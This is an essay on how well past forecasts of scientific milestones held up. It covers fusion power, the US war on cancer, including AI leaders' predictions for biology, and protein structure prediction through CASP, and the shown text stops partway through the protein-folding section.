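The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes a temperature of about 100 million degrees. The plasma must also be dense enough for frequent collisions and hold its heat long enough for the reactions to release as much energy as the heating used. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how temperature, density and heat retention time determine the energy gain, a relation that the British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955.

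The usual measure of progress is the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time. A magnetic machine holds a thin plasma for seconds, while a laser squeezes a speck of fuel to enormous density for about a ten-billionth of a second. Density and time can make up for each other, but *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) warns that temperature can't be traded for either. The American experiment MagLIF reached a triple product that would mean break-even in a magnetic machine at the right temperature, but its plasma was several times too cold.

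Scientific gain, written *Q*, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. At *Q* = 1 the two are equal. A power plant needs a much higher *Q* to generate more electricity than it uses. Suppose its heaters deliver 40% of the electricity they use to the fuel, and its turbines convert 40% of the heat they receive into electricity (both figures invented). Each unit of heating then takes 2.5 units of electricity, and the plasma returns *Q* + 1 units of heat, which yield 0.4(*Q* + 1) units of electricity. The plant produces net electricity only if *Q* exceeds 5.25. Commercial power also requires a competitive price and a machine that runs most of the year. A forecast of "fusion" can refer to any of these achievements, which may be decades apart.

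### Fission or flight?

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made the best-known early forecast when he opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. He predicted that somebody would learn to release fusion energy "in a controlled manner" by about 1975 (quoted in International Atomic Energy Agency [IAEA], 2008). *Time*'s *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha considered the date conservative. On a generous reading of Bhabha's own words, the forecast came true in 1991, when the Joint European Torus (JET) in England briefly produced about two megawatts of fusion power, but fusion has still not provided the useful electric power that *Time* described.

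Bhabha's reference class contained only one case, nuclear fission. He reminded the audience that the first fission reactor was less than fifteen years old, and by then several countries were building nuclear power stations. But unlike fusion, fission happens in solid fuel at manageable temperatures, and the neutrons that trigger it have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them.

At the next Geneva conference, in 1958, the American physicist Edward Teller compared fusion with flying. He argued that the pioneers of flight had needed to understand turbulent air, and that fusion researchers needed to understand the turbulence of magnetized plasma but had not yet asked the important questions about it. Teller thought fusion could be done but would have no practical importance in the twentieth century. He was right, although the foreword to the IAEA booklet credits him with predicting the opposite.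 Unlike Bhabha, Teller chose his comparison by asking which science was missing, though one success doesn't prove much about that method.

Peter Thonemann, a leading British fusion researcher, expected it to take ten years to learn whether fusion could generate electricity and another ten to learn whether it would pay. According to Modern Power Systems, Bhabha stuck to his date when a reporter asked him a couple of years later how long fusion would now take, answering, "Twenty minus two."

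### The 1976 plan and its five budgets

The most careful of the old forecasts made the date depend on funding. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five levels of effort, each with its own date for a demonstration reactor that would supply electricity and lead to commercial plants.

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in billions of 1978 dollars |
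|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Going slowly would have saved nothing overall, because the laboratories' annual running costs would have continued for longer. Only the crash program was much more expensive.

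ERDA's planners also listed physics results as a separate influence on the date. At the aggressive funding level, a reactor based on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber invented in the Soviet Union, would run in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If the physics looked poor in a 1979 review, the planners would reassess, and they gave no date for that case. The gap between good and disappointing results at a fixed budget was therefore ten years, compared with fifteen years between the fastest and slowest of the expanding budgets.

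Congress adopted the goal in a 1980 act, but presidents and later Congresses never carried it out. For 1986, the aggressive plan called for $794 million and the moderate one for $506 million, both in 1978 dollars. According to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), magnetic fusion received $361.5 million that year, or about $220 million in 1978 dollars. The planners had said that a reactor might never be built at the lowest level of effort, and actual spending was closer to that level than to any other.

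The forecast of 1998 was never tested, because its condition was not met. The same thing happened twice more. In 1990 a government panel recommended a target of 2025, assuming that the yearly budget would nearly double to $620 million by 1996. In 1995 another panel called 2025 reasonable if the money was available, the American Institute of Physics reported. The energy department's plan called for $366 million in 1996, but Congress provided $244 million, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004). The program soon dropped its target date.

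Predicting a date for fusion power required forecasting congressional funding as well as progress in plasma physics. Conn (1999) argues in *Reflections on Fusion's History* that outside events, often global ones, caused all the major rises and falls in support, and that scientific results alone never produced a large and lasting increase. The official estimate of the time until a demonstration reactor grew from 22 years in 1976 to 35 in 1990. The base-rate formula, which adds a year of waiting for each year of failure, would have given 36. The close match is probably a coincidence, but the formula did not require a budget forecast.

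### Ignition, ten years late

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had a budget and a deadline. It is mainly used for nuclear weapons research. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a peppercorn-sized capsule in the cylinder, and the recoil crushes the fuel inside the capsule. If the center gets hot enough, fusion there heats the surrounding fuel and the burn spreads.

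Livermore's campaign aimed to achieve ignition by September 2012. Science News' *Ignition Failed* attributes much of the laboratory's confidence to simulations with more than a million lines of code, which drew on measurements from hundreds of thermonuclear explosions and took days or weeks to run on the fastest supercomputers. George Miller, the laboratory's director, said in 2009 that he expected ignition relatively soon after the facility started up. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012) reports that the campaign ended on schedule without achieving ignition and had also missed an intermediate goal.

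The shortfall was large. Physicists used a score on which 1.0 stood for a yield of one megajoule, and a review for the US Department of Energy put NIF at 0.1, even though the best codes had predicted ignition or at least strong self-heating. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reports that the fuel reached about half the expected compression. Government reviewers listed several errors in the models:

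- The capsule received less drive than predicted, because the models did not properly capture how the laser light interacted with plasma inside the cylinder.
- The implosions were more lopsided than expected, so some of the inward motion never became heat and pressure at the center.
- Capsule material mixed into the fuel under conditions in which the models had predicted that the layers would stay separate. Such material radiates heat away and cools the center.
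- The models had the wrong values for how some materials absorb radiation and respond to pressure.

*New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) describes how Livermore's physicists had by then added newly identified effects to the simulations and greatly narrowed the gap with the measurements. Designing a successful shot was harder than explaining the failed ones. In August 2021 one shot produced a spreading burn, which some physicists count as ignition. The stricter definition, adopted by the US National Academies, requires more fusion energy than laser energy. NIF met it on December 5, 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules from the fuel, a scientific gain of 1.5. In April 2025 a shot released about 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13.

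NIF's laser drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, about a hundred times the energy the fuel released, so the facility was still far from being a power plant. But the forecast of ignition was clear enough to be proved wrong, and ignition came ten years later than forecast even though the laboratory had excellent simulations and a finished machine.

### Where ITER and the private companies stand

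Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, are building ITER, a very large tokamak in southern France. It is designed to reach a gain of ten but will not generate electricity. When the project began in 2006, the partners expected a first plasma in 2016. They later moved the date to 2019 and then to 2025, and under the 2024 schedule research operation starts in 2034.

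The start of operation with deuterium and tritium matters more for energy. It was planned for 2027 in the 2010 schedule, 2035 in the 2016 schedule and 2039 in the current one, so the remaining wait was 17 years, then 19, then 15. Expected dates for preventing metastasis receded similarly in the Japanese surveys, but outsiders can at least track ITER's progress by counting its parts.

By that count, ITER had a good year in 2026. Workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place in late November, and the last two are due by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). But the partners had already extended the schedule, and assembling the core is only part of the work left before 2039. Europe's share of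 the cost has risen to €25.8 billion. On December 2 the European Commission published a fusion strategy with a 2034 deadline for rules and financing, not for electricity, as Feore (2026) points out in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*.

Private companies give much earlier dates. In 2025 Wurzel and Hsu listed 2027 for SPARC, a tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. SPARC should hold its heat for about a fifth as long as ITER but at four times the density, so its triple product would be nearly as high. Stronger magnets make this possible in a much smaller machine. SPARC is meant to show scientific gain, with a power plant to follow. Another American company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. These forecasts should be scored separately, because SPARC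 could succeed without generating any electricity.

### Too little money, or too little physics?

Dean blames a lack of funding. The United States never built a major new machine to follow its Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), and he thinks that a smaller ignition experiment, canceled in the 1990s, would probably have worked by 2004. Dean is not neutral, because he chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, but the record of the 1980s supports him. After the oil crisis of 1973, governments paid for three large tokamaks, TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60, and engineers built each in about six years. ERDA forecast TFTR's start reasonably well for a machine of a new size, scheduling it for mid-1981, about eighteen months before it first ran in December 1982.

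Money explains much less about the first two decades. Researchers on both sides of the Cold War had worked in secret, and when they compared results in 1958, they found that they had all failed to overcome the same plasma instabilities. Most machines kept leaking plasma through the 1960s, until Soviet physicists reported in 1968 that their T-3 tokamak held a much hotter plasma than other machines. Larger budgets might have produced that result sooner, but in 1955 no amount of money could have guaranteed it.

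The physics also caused trouble after 1976. When researchers added powerful heaters to medium-sized tokamaks in the early 1980s, confinement worsened enough to threaten the case for tokamak power plants. In 1982, researchers using the German tokamak ASDEX discovered by chance an operating mode, now called H-mode, in which the plasma held its heat much better. An American program with an aggressive budget would have run into the same problem, and when it succeeded would have depended on someone finding a solution. At NIF, the capsules failed to ignite even though the laser was finished and paid for.

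Neither explanation fits ITER very well. The partners have kept paying, and its recent delays are largely due to badly fitting vessel sections and cracked cooling pipes. In 2008 the American physicist Dale Meade wrote in the IAEA booklet that fusion could prove its scientific and technological feasibility by 2025 if nations continued their support. They broadly did continue to support ITER, but the date passed with the machine unfinished. Lack of money is probably the main reason the United States had no demonstration reactor in 1998, but it can't explain missed fusion forecasts in general, because the well-funded projects were late too.

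### Was the triple product easier to forecast?

In a 2008 booklet, the IAEA reported that the triple product had doubled every 1.8 years since the invention of the tokamak. The values compiled by Wurzel and Hsu show how far that trend holds.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.02 |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 24 |
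| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 120 |
| 1991 | JET, England | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 790 |
| 2027, projected | SPARC, United States | about 6,200 |
| 2039, projected | ITER, France | 7,400 |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years on average. It doubled about every fourteen months until 1984 and about every four years after that. A forecaster in 1976 who extended the line from T-3 through PLT would have expected TFTR's record by 1984, eleven years too soon.

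The trend then stopped, and no tokamak has beaten the 1995 value in the three decades since. The IAEA was still quoting the doubling time thirteen years after that record. Had the value kept doubling every 1.8 years, tokamaks would have reached ITER's planned value in about 2001. Each large step required a bigger or better machine, and governments did not finish the next one. The trend was therefore a somewhat better guide than the official dates while new machines kept arriving, but no better once they stopped.

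The triple product has limits even as a guide to energy. TFTR's record depended on unusually hot plasma, while JET achieved the highest gain of any tokamak, about 0.67, in 1997 with a lower triple product. JET later set records for total energy, including 69 megajoules in a 2023 experiment, but the gain in that experiment was only 0.37 because operators were testing long pulses for ITER. At NIF, the best shots have a lower triple product than weaker ones because fuel that burns well blows itself apart sooner.

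### What fusion is a fair comparison for

Fusion is a fair comparison for goals that known physics permits and instruments can verify, but that depend on a complex system nobody can yet simulate reliably. It is especially apt when each serious test needs a new machine that takes a decade to build. Forecasters of such goals can put some trust in the date for the next machine if it is funded and others have built similar ones. They should put little trust in dates for what it will achieve, and almost none in dates for the machine after that. Having several routes to the goal also helps less than one might expect. Tokamaks, magnetic mirrors and pinches were all candidates in 1976, but they all depended on plasma behavior that was poorly understood, so their failures were not independent.

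The comparison is weaker for fields where experiments are cheap to repeat. NIF took ten years to recover from its missed deadline, but it could test new capsules throughout that time, while ITER's designers have waited since the 1990s to learn whether their plasma will behave as planned. A field that runs thousands of experiments a week might work through the same number of surprises much faster.

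Fusion is a poor reference class for forecasting when scientists will explain a phenomenon. ITER's designers rely on H-mode, a high-confinement plasma state, though theorists still disagree about exactly why it occurs. Engineers could measure how well it retained heat and base their designs on those measurements, so the date of a working reactor provides little evidence about when anyone will understand the plasma inside it.

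## The war on cancer

Fusion researchers knew which reaction they wanted, but biologists did not understand the causes of cancer when American politicians applied the same kind of planning to it in 1971. That January President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure. According to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, he called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and took people to the moon. Nixon thought "efficient management" had helped in both cases and that cancer research needed more of it. When he signed the National Cancer Act on December 23, he said in his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* that perhaps no other law he had signed could bring so much hope.

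Most biomedical scientists had opposed the plan, as had the National Institutes of Health, which oversees the National Cancer Institute (NCI). *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig 1977) describes how a small group of well-connected private citizens, led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker, got it through Congress anyway. The Senate passed its version by 79 votes to 1 and the House by 350 to 5. A panel whose members Lasker had largely picked told the Senate that nobody fully understood the nature of cancer, but that the past decade's discoveries had opened more promising lines of research than ever before. The scientists were more aware that turning a laboratory finding into a treatment is slow and uncertain.

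### Newton's laws and childhood leukemia

Critics of the moon comparison objected that the engineers had already known the basic science. Physicists understood how uranium nuclei split before anyone began building a bomb, and Newton's laws were almost three centuries old when Apollo flew. The best-known version of the objection was that an all-out attack on cancer would be like trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

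Later accounts attribute this remark to Sol Spiegelman, a geneticist at Columbia University, but it is hard to trace to the debate. The index of Rettig's history lists many of the scientists who testified and more than twenty passages on the moon comparison, but it does not list Spiegelman. He sounded hopeful in February 1971; Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* (1971) quotes him as saying that work on cancer viruses was yielding "central information about the nature of the cancer cell".

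Others have since made the same point. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, Craig Thompson, then the center's president, calls the moon landing primarily a feat of engineering. When the Obama administration announced a cancer "moonshot" in 2016, Casadevall and Fang (2016) argued in *Moonshot Science* that such a project works only if scientists already understand the problem well enough to engineer a solution. They thought that scientists' understanding of cancer biology still had too many gaps, 45 years after the National Cancer Act, but they expected the effort to produce useful, unplanned discoveries.

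The optimists of 1971 had evidence. Acute leukemia had once killed children within weeks or months, but by then drugs brought nine in ten into remission, and half were alive five years later. At the NCI, Vincent DeVita and Paul Carbone were treating advanced Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph nodes, with four drugs at once. One patient, a Newsweek correspondent whose weight had fallen to 119 pounds, was back at work and free of the disease almost three years after his last dose. Doctors had worked out these treatments largely by trial and error, without a theory of cancer comparable to Newton's laws.

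But most of the drugs killed cells only while they were dividing, so they worked poorly on cancers in which few cells divide at any one time. Nobody had comparable drugs for breast cancer or other solid tumors. Anyone who used childhood leukemia as the reference class for cancer in general was therefore forecasting from the cases that had turned out easiest to treat.

### Six dated goals

In 1969 a lobbying group, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, ran a newspaper advertisement asking why the country should not try to conquer cancer by its 200th birthday, in 1976. The House of Representatives included that date in a resolution the following year, and five more targets followed.

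| Target | Set in | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer | 1969–70 | 1976 | Missed |
| Cut mortality by a third | 1971 | 1980 | Missed; the death rate rose |
| Cut mortality by two-thirds | 1971 | 2000 | Missed |
| Halve the age-adjusted death rate | Mid-1980s | 2000 | Missed |
| Eliminate suffering and death from cancer | 2003 | 2015 | Missed |
| Halve the death rate in 25 years | 2022 | 2047 | Still open |

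The two targets of 1971 came from Frank Rauscher, a virologist and administrator at the NCI who soon became its director. He told Newsweek that both were "very real", although the magazine warned that no cure was in sight.

All the misses were large. Halving the death rate between 1985 and 2000 would have required a fall of about 4.5% a year. The rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen 34% by 2023, an average of 1.3% a year (American Cancer Society, 2026). At that pace, it will reach half its peak in about 2044.

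The 2015 goal was the most ambitious of the later ones. Andrew von Eschenbach, the NCI's director, announced it to his advisory board in February 2003 (The Cancer Letter, *NCI Director Sets A Goal*, 2003). Many scientists called it unrealistic. The American Association for Cancer Research praised it at a meeting where its officials also thanked von Eschenbach for a $2 million subsidy (The Cancer Letter, *AACR Thanks NCI For Funds*, 2003). Scientists who depend on an agency's money have little reason to tell its director that a date is impossible.

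When the person announcing a date also wants funding for the work, outsiders can't easily tell whether the date is a goal or a forecast. Von Eschenbach called his a "challenge goal", and a director may set an unreachable target to make people work harder. But the headline of the institute's own interview with him, *2015* (Miller, 2003), called the year "a target date", and Rauscher plainly meant his targets as predictions. Outsiders should probably give such dates little weight in either case.

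President Joe Biden's 2022 goal also shows how much wording matters. Nautilus' *Biology Beyond* (2022) described the goal as halving annual deaths, but the White House had promised to halve the death rate. The number of deaths depends on the population's size and age. It rose from 433,795 in 1982 to a projected 626,140 in 2026, even though the age-adjusted rate had fallen by a third from its peak. Halving the rate by 2047 requires a fall of about 2.7% a year, roughly twice the average since 1991. Halving the number would be far harder because the population is growing and aging.

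### Bailar counts the dead

*Progress Against Cancer?*, by the biostatisticians Bailar and Smith (1986), was the most influential assessment of the war. It found that cancer deaths had risen while survival had improved slightly. Between 1962 and 1982 the number of Americans dying of cancer each year rose by 56%. Adjusting for population growth reduced the increase to 25%. Adjusting for age as well, by weighting each age group's death rate by its share of the 1980 population, reduced it to 8.7%, from 170.2 to 185.1 deaths per 100,000 people. Among white patients, five-year survival, adjusted for other causes of death, rose from 46.8% for those diagnosed in 1973 to 49.2% for those diagnosed in 1978.

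Bailar and Smith chose the age-adjusted death rate as the best single measure, because earlier detection can improve survival figures without saving anyone. Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients die within five years, and that a new test then finds tumors in 50 more people that would never have harmed them. Five-year survival rises from 50% to 67%, but the same 50 people die. In trials of lung cancer screening, doctors had similarly found more tumors, at earlier stages, and reported better survival, but overall mortality had hardly changed.

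Colleagues suggested leaving out lung cancer, which smoking had made much more common. Without it, the 8% rise in the death rate since 1950 became a 13% fall. But stomach and cervical cancers had also been changing for reasons largely unrelated to treatment. When Bailar and Smith excluded those too, the rate fell only from 130.1 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980. They called 35 years of work on treatment "a qualified failure", urged a shift toward prevention, and said the goal for 2000 was out of reach.

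DeVita, by then the NCI's director, reportedly told his advisory board that the article was irresponsible and purposefully misleading. In a letter to the journal, he and David Korn of Stanford objected more usefully that mortality figures lag behind advances in treatment. Many people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed between 1972 and 1975, before doctors had adopted or even read about some of the better treatments.

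Deborah Del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas objected to combining all ages. Between 1950 and 1980, the cancer death rate had fallen by 31% among people aged 30 to 34 and risen by 21% among those aged 65 to 69. With lung, stomach and cervical cancer excluded, it had fallen in every age group they listed below 65. They suspected that part of the rise among the old came from better diagnosis, because doctors in 1950 had more often attributed old people's deaths to senility. Another correspondent, Albert Braverman, thought both sides were too practical. He asked how many cancers other than lung cancer anyone knew how to prevent, and wanted the money to go to basic research.

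Eleven years later, little had changed. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) found that the rate had risen from 189.6 in 1970 to 203.0 in 1991, then fallen to 200.9 in 1994. (These figures are higher than the earlier ones partly because they were weighted to the 1990 population, which was older.) Death rates had fallen by about a quarter among people under 55 and risen by 15% to 20% among people 55 and older. Deaths from the main childhood cancers had halved, entirely because of better treatment, but children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993.

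The National Cancer Institute (1997) replied that it had calculated a drop of 2.6% since 1991, compared with Bailar and Gornik's 1%. The choice of age weights probably explains part of the difference. Government figures used the populations of 1940 and 1970, which had fewer old people, so falling death rates among the young counted for more. Bailar was less rigorous about his remedy than about his statistics. He had suggested spending two-thirds of the NCI's budget on prevention, but called the fraction a "rubber number" when The Cancer Letter asked where it came from.

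Bailar and Gornik also made a forecast that came true. They wrote that even if the rate rose again, it would surely resume its decline within a few years, because Americans had been giving up smoking for decades. This was a better basis for a date than anything the NCI had used, because it didn't require predicting a discovery. People had already measured the decline in smoking, and doctors knew roughly how long lung cancer rates take to follow.

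### Who gets credit for the fall?

The death rate has declined ever since. *Cancer statistics, 2026* estimates that 4.8 million deaths were averted between 1991 and 2023, and credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The figure is the difference between actual deaths and the number expected if the 1991 rates had continued.

The American Cancer Society's summary doesn't separate the effects of reduced smoking, screening and treatment, but Katrina Goddard and colleagues at the NCI estimated them in 2024 for five common cancers: breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate. Their models estimated that 5.9 million deaths were averted between 1975 and 2020. Reduced smoking accounted for about 58% of them, screening for most of another fifth, and treatment for the remaining fifth. Treatment's share for all cancers is probably somewhat higher, because the five did not include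 leukemia, Hodgkin's disease or testicular cancer, which drugs have helped most against.

These estimates support Bailar on prevention and DeVita on delay. Treatment accounted for about three-quarters of the averted deaths from breast cancer, and much of that benefit came from drugs that were just coming into wide use when Bailar and Smith published. Their data ended in 1982, too early to show the benefit. But the largest gain came from people not smoking. Epidemiologists had shown by the 1950s that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer, long before anyone could say what smoke does to a cell's genes. Most of the progress on the measure that Bailar and the NCI both accepted needed neither an explanation of cancer nor a cure.

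### Three clocks

Someone asking in 1971 when the war on cancer would be won could have meant when biologists would learn how a normal cell turns cancerous, when that knowledge would produce a drug, or when fewer people would die of cancer. These events happened decades apart, and not in that order.

Scientists made fast progress in explaining cancer, though not by the route they had expected. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently found an enzyme that lets certain viruses copy their genes into a cell's DNA. Many researchers hoped it would show that viruses cause most human cancer, but that turned out to be wrong. Temin himself correctly told Newsweek that a useful therapy would take "fantastic luck" and that the real gain was a set of new tools. In 1976, the year by which the lobbyists had wanted a cure, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues published the key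 paper. They had studied one of these viruses, which causes tumors in chickens, and traced its cancer-causing gene, or oncogene, to a normal gene in healthy cells. Such genes normally help regulate how cells multiply, and damage can turn them into oncogenes, according to Harvard Magazine.

Twenty years later, Sporn (1996), in *The war on cancer*, wrote that advances in molecular biology had yet to affect mortality statistics. He thought researchers had concentrated too much on why cells multiply, when patients die because cancer invades nearby tissue and spreads to other organs. Over the same period, Japanese experts kept pushing back the date by which they expected that spread to be preventable. A real advance in understanding can still fail to explain the part of the problem that matters for a given forecast.

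Imatinib, sold as Gleevec, is the standard example of a drug that came from understanding an oncogene. It treats chronic myeloid leukemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. Trastuzumab, an antibody that targets the product of another oncogene, reached breast cancer patients in 1998, but imatinib's history is easier to date because it begins with a single observation.

| Year | Step | Years since the first finding |
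|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Peter Nowell and David Hungerford report an abnormally small chromosome in patients' leukemia cells | 0 |
| 1973 | Janet Rowley shows that chromosomes 9 and 22 have exchanged pieces | 13 |
| 1985 | Researchers establish that the exchange joins two genes, *BCR* and *ABL*, into one | 25 |
| 1990 | Baltimore and others show that the joined gene causes a similar leukemia in mice | 30 |
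| 1996 | Brian Druker and colleagues report that the future drug kills cells carrying the joined gene | 36 |
| 1998 | The first patients take it | 38 |
| 2001 | The US Food and Drug Administration approves it | 41 |

The 41-year total depends on the starting point. In 1960 nobody could tell whether the small chromosome caused the disease or was a side effect of it, and the methods for reading genes did not exist. By 1985 biologists knew what the abnormality was, and the drug took sixteen years from then. The trials took only three years because nearly every patient in the early stage of the disease responded to an adequate dose.

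Imatinib is also an unusually favorable case. A single fusion gene drives chronic myeloid leukemia in its early stage, while most solid tumors carry many mutations and often become resistant when a drug blocks one of them. Forecasters who used imatinib as the reference class for targeted drugs repeated the mistake made in 1971 with childhood leukemia. Imatinib lets most patients live for decades with a disease that used to be fatal, but that disease causes well under 1% of American cancer deaths. The national cancer death rate had started falling ten years before the drug's approval, mainly for other reasons.

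### Could AI compress the decades?

The heads of AI companies have recently made forecasts that resemble those of 1971. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought that new cancer cases and cancer deaths could both fall by 95% or more. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the end of all disease might be within reach in about a decade.

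Amodei's argument is more careful than a comparison with the moon landing. His timeline starts only when AI systems outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and he expects those systems to run whole research programs, including inventing new laboratory methods. He accepts that experiments, human trials and regulators will slow them down. But he argues that trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect gets through trials quickly.

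The imatinib dates support him on that point. If AI had made the 38 years of research before the first patient ten times faster, and the trials had taken just as long, the whole process would have taken about seven years. Some steps would be hard to speed up that much, since the researchers of 1990 had to wait for their mice to fall ill. Prevention research is even harder to speed up. To show that a drug keeps healthy people from getting cancer, researchers have to wait for cancers to appear in the untreated group, and a 95% drop in new cases would depend on preventive drugs or habits.

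The past trend also implies a smaller reduction than Amodei suggests. He put the decline in cancer death rates at about 2% a year, but it has averaged 1.3% since 1991. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 48% in fifty years and 73% in a century. Even a century of progress packed into a decade would fall short of 95%, unless the progress were also of a better kind. Since more than half of the averted deaths in Goddard's estimate came from less smoking, much of the historical decline is not something that faster laboratory research would have accelerated.

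Death rates can't test these forecasts yet. The American figures published in 2026 end in 2023, before Amodei wrote his essay, and a treatment discovered now would affect them only after trials, approval and wide use. Drugs entering trials would be an earlier but weaker sign, because laboratories have produced promising compounds throughout the war on cancer. A more informative test is the share of AI-designed drugs that succeed in large trials, compared with other drugs for the same diseases. If AI-designed drugs succeed much more often, forecasters will have a reason to expect death rates to fall faster than 1.3% a year.

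## Protein folding

Drug designers want to know the shape of their target protein. Imatinib, for example, treats chronic myeloid leukemia by fitting into a pocket of the abnormal protein that causes it. In 2020 an AI program predicted protein shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them, which researchers had been trying to do for half a century. But it did not show how a protein folds into its shape. "Protein folding" covers several questions, and success in predicting shapes brought little progress on the others.

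### Anfinsen's enzyme and Levinthal's sum

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds. A cell joins them in the order a gene specifies. Most chains then fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do.

Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids, with chemicals that also broke the four sulfur bonds within its chain, and the enzyme stopped working. When he removed the chemicals, the chain refolded and regained nearly all its activity. The eight amino acids that form the bonds can pair off in 105 ways, so chance can't explain the recovery. When Anfinsen let the bonds form while the chain was still unfolded, the product had only about 1% of its normal activity. The sequence of amino acids alone therefore determined the enzyme's shape. Anfinsen proposed that a protein's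 natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable arrangement of the chain in its surroundings, and shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could not find this shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at ten trillion shapes a second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Levinthal concluded that something must guide the chain. Even a little guidance would greatly shorten the search, because if the chain could settle each position separately, it would need at most 300 trials.

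These results left biologists with three problems, much as Ken Dill and Justin MacCallum divided them in a 2012 review:

- **Structure prediction:** what final shape will a given sequence take?
- **Folding forces:** which attractions and repulsions make that shape the most stable?
- **Folding path:** which intermediate shapes does the chain pass through, in what order and how fast?

By the 1960s, chemists roughly understood the forces that fold proteins. Oily amino acids tend to gather in the protein's core, away from water, while hydrogen bonds and electric charges help determine the details of its shape. But large energy contributions nearly cancel, so it is hard to calculate which of two similar shapes is more stable.

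Researchers have worked out folding paths one protein at a time. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, simulated the motion of every atom in twelve small proteins and saw them fold. All twelve were proteins that fold quickly and have no more than 80 amino acids. Specialists still disagree about whether proteins in general fold by assembling small units in a fixed order or whether copies of the same protein take many routes to the same shape.

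### A blind test for structure prediction

The obvious way to test a predicted protein structure is to compare it with one that experimenters have measured. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some of them had "predicted" structures they already knew. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how John Moult of the University of Maryland and others responded in 1994 with a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction).

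Every two years, CASP's organizers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved or will soon solve, but have not released. Teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures without knowing which team made each prediction. Few long-range forecasts in science have had such clear outcomes or been scored so regularly.

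The main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted chain over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, roughly the width of an atom. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 40% of a model's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the model scores 70. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues say that random models score about 20, models with the right overall fold score about 50, and models as accurate as those built from experimental data score above 95.

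Hard targets are proteins with no detectable relative of known structure. For easier targets, a team can start from a relative's structure, because related proteins keep much the same fold even when their sequences have become very different.

| Year | Round | Best results for single proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | CASP1 | Essentially random on hard targets |
| 1996 | CASP2 | Somewhat better on hard targets |
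| 1998–2002 | CASP3–5 | Gains mainly on targets of medium difficulty |
| 2004–2016 | CASP6–12 | Little overall progress; about 40 on hard targets by the end |
| 2018 | CASP13 | Over 60 on hard targets |
| 2020 | CASP14 | AlphaFold 2 has a median of 92.4 on all targets and usually exceeds 80 on the hardest |
| 2022 | CASP15 | Slightly better than 2020 |
| 2024 | CASP16 | Almost no further change |

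Prediction methods still improved during the slow years. After the 2006 round, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) reported in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that models were improving on the structure of the best available related protein and that automatic programs were catching up with human teams. But knowledge of the folding forces helped little. In the first round, adjusting a model to lower its calculated energy seemed only to make its errors worse. Later physics-based methods had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not work on larger ones.

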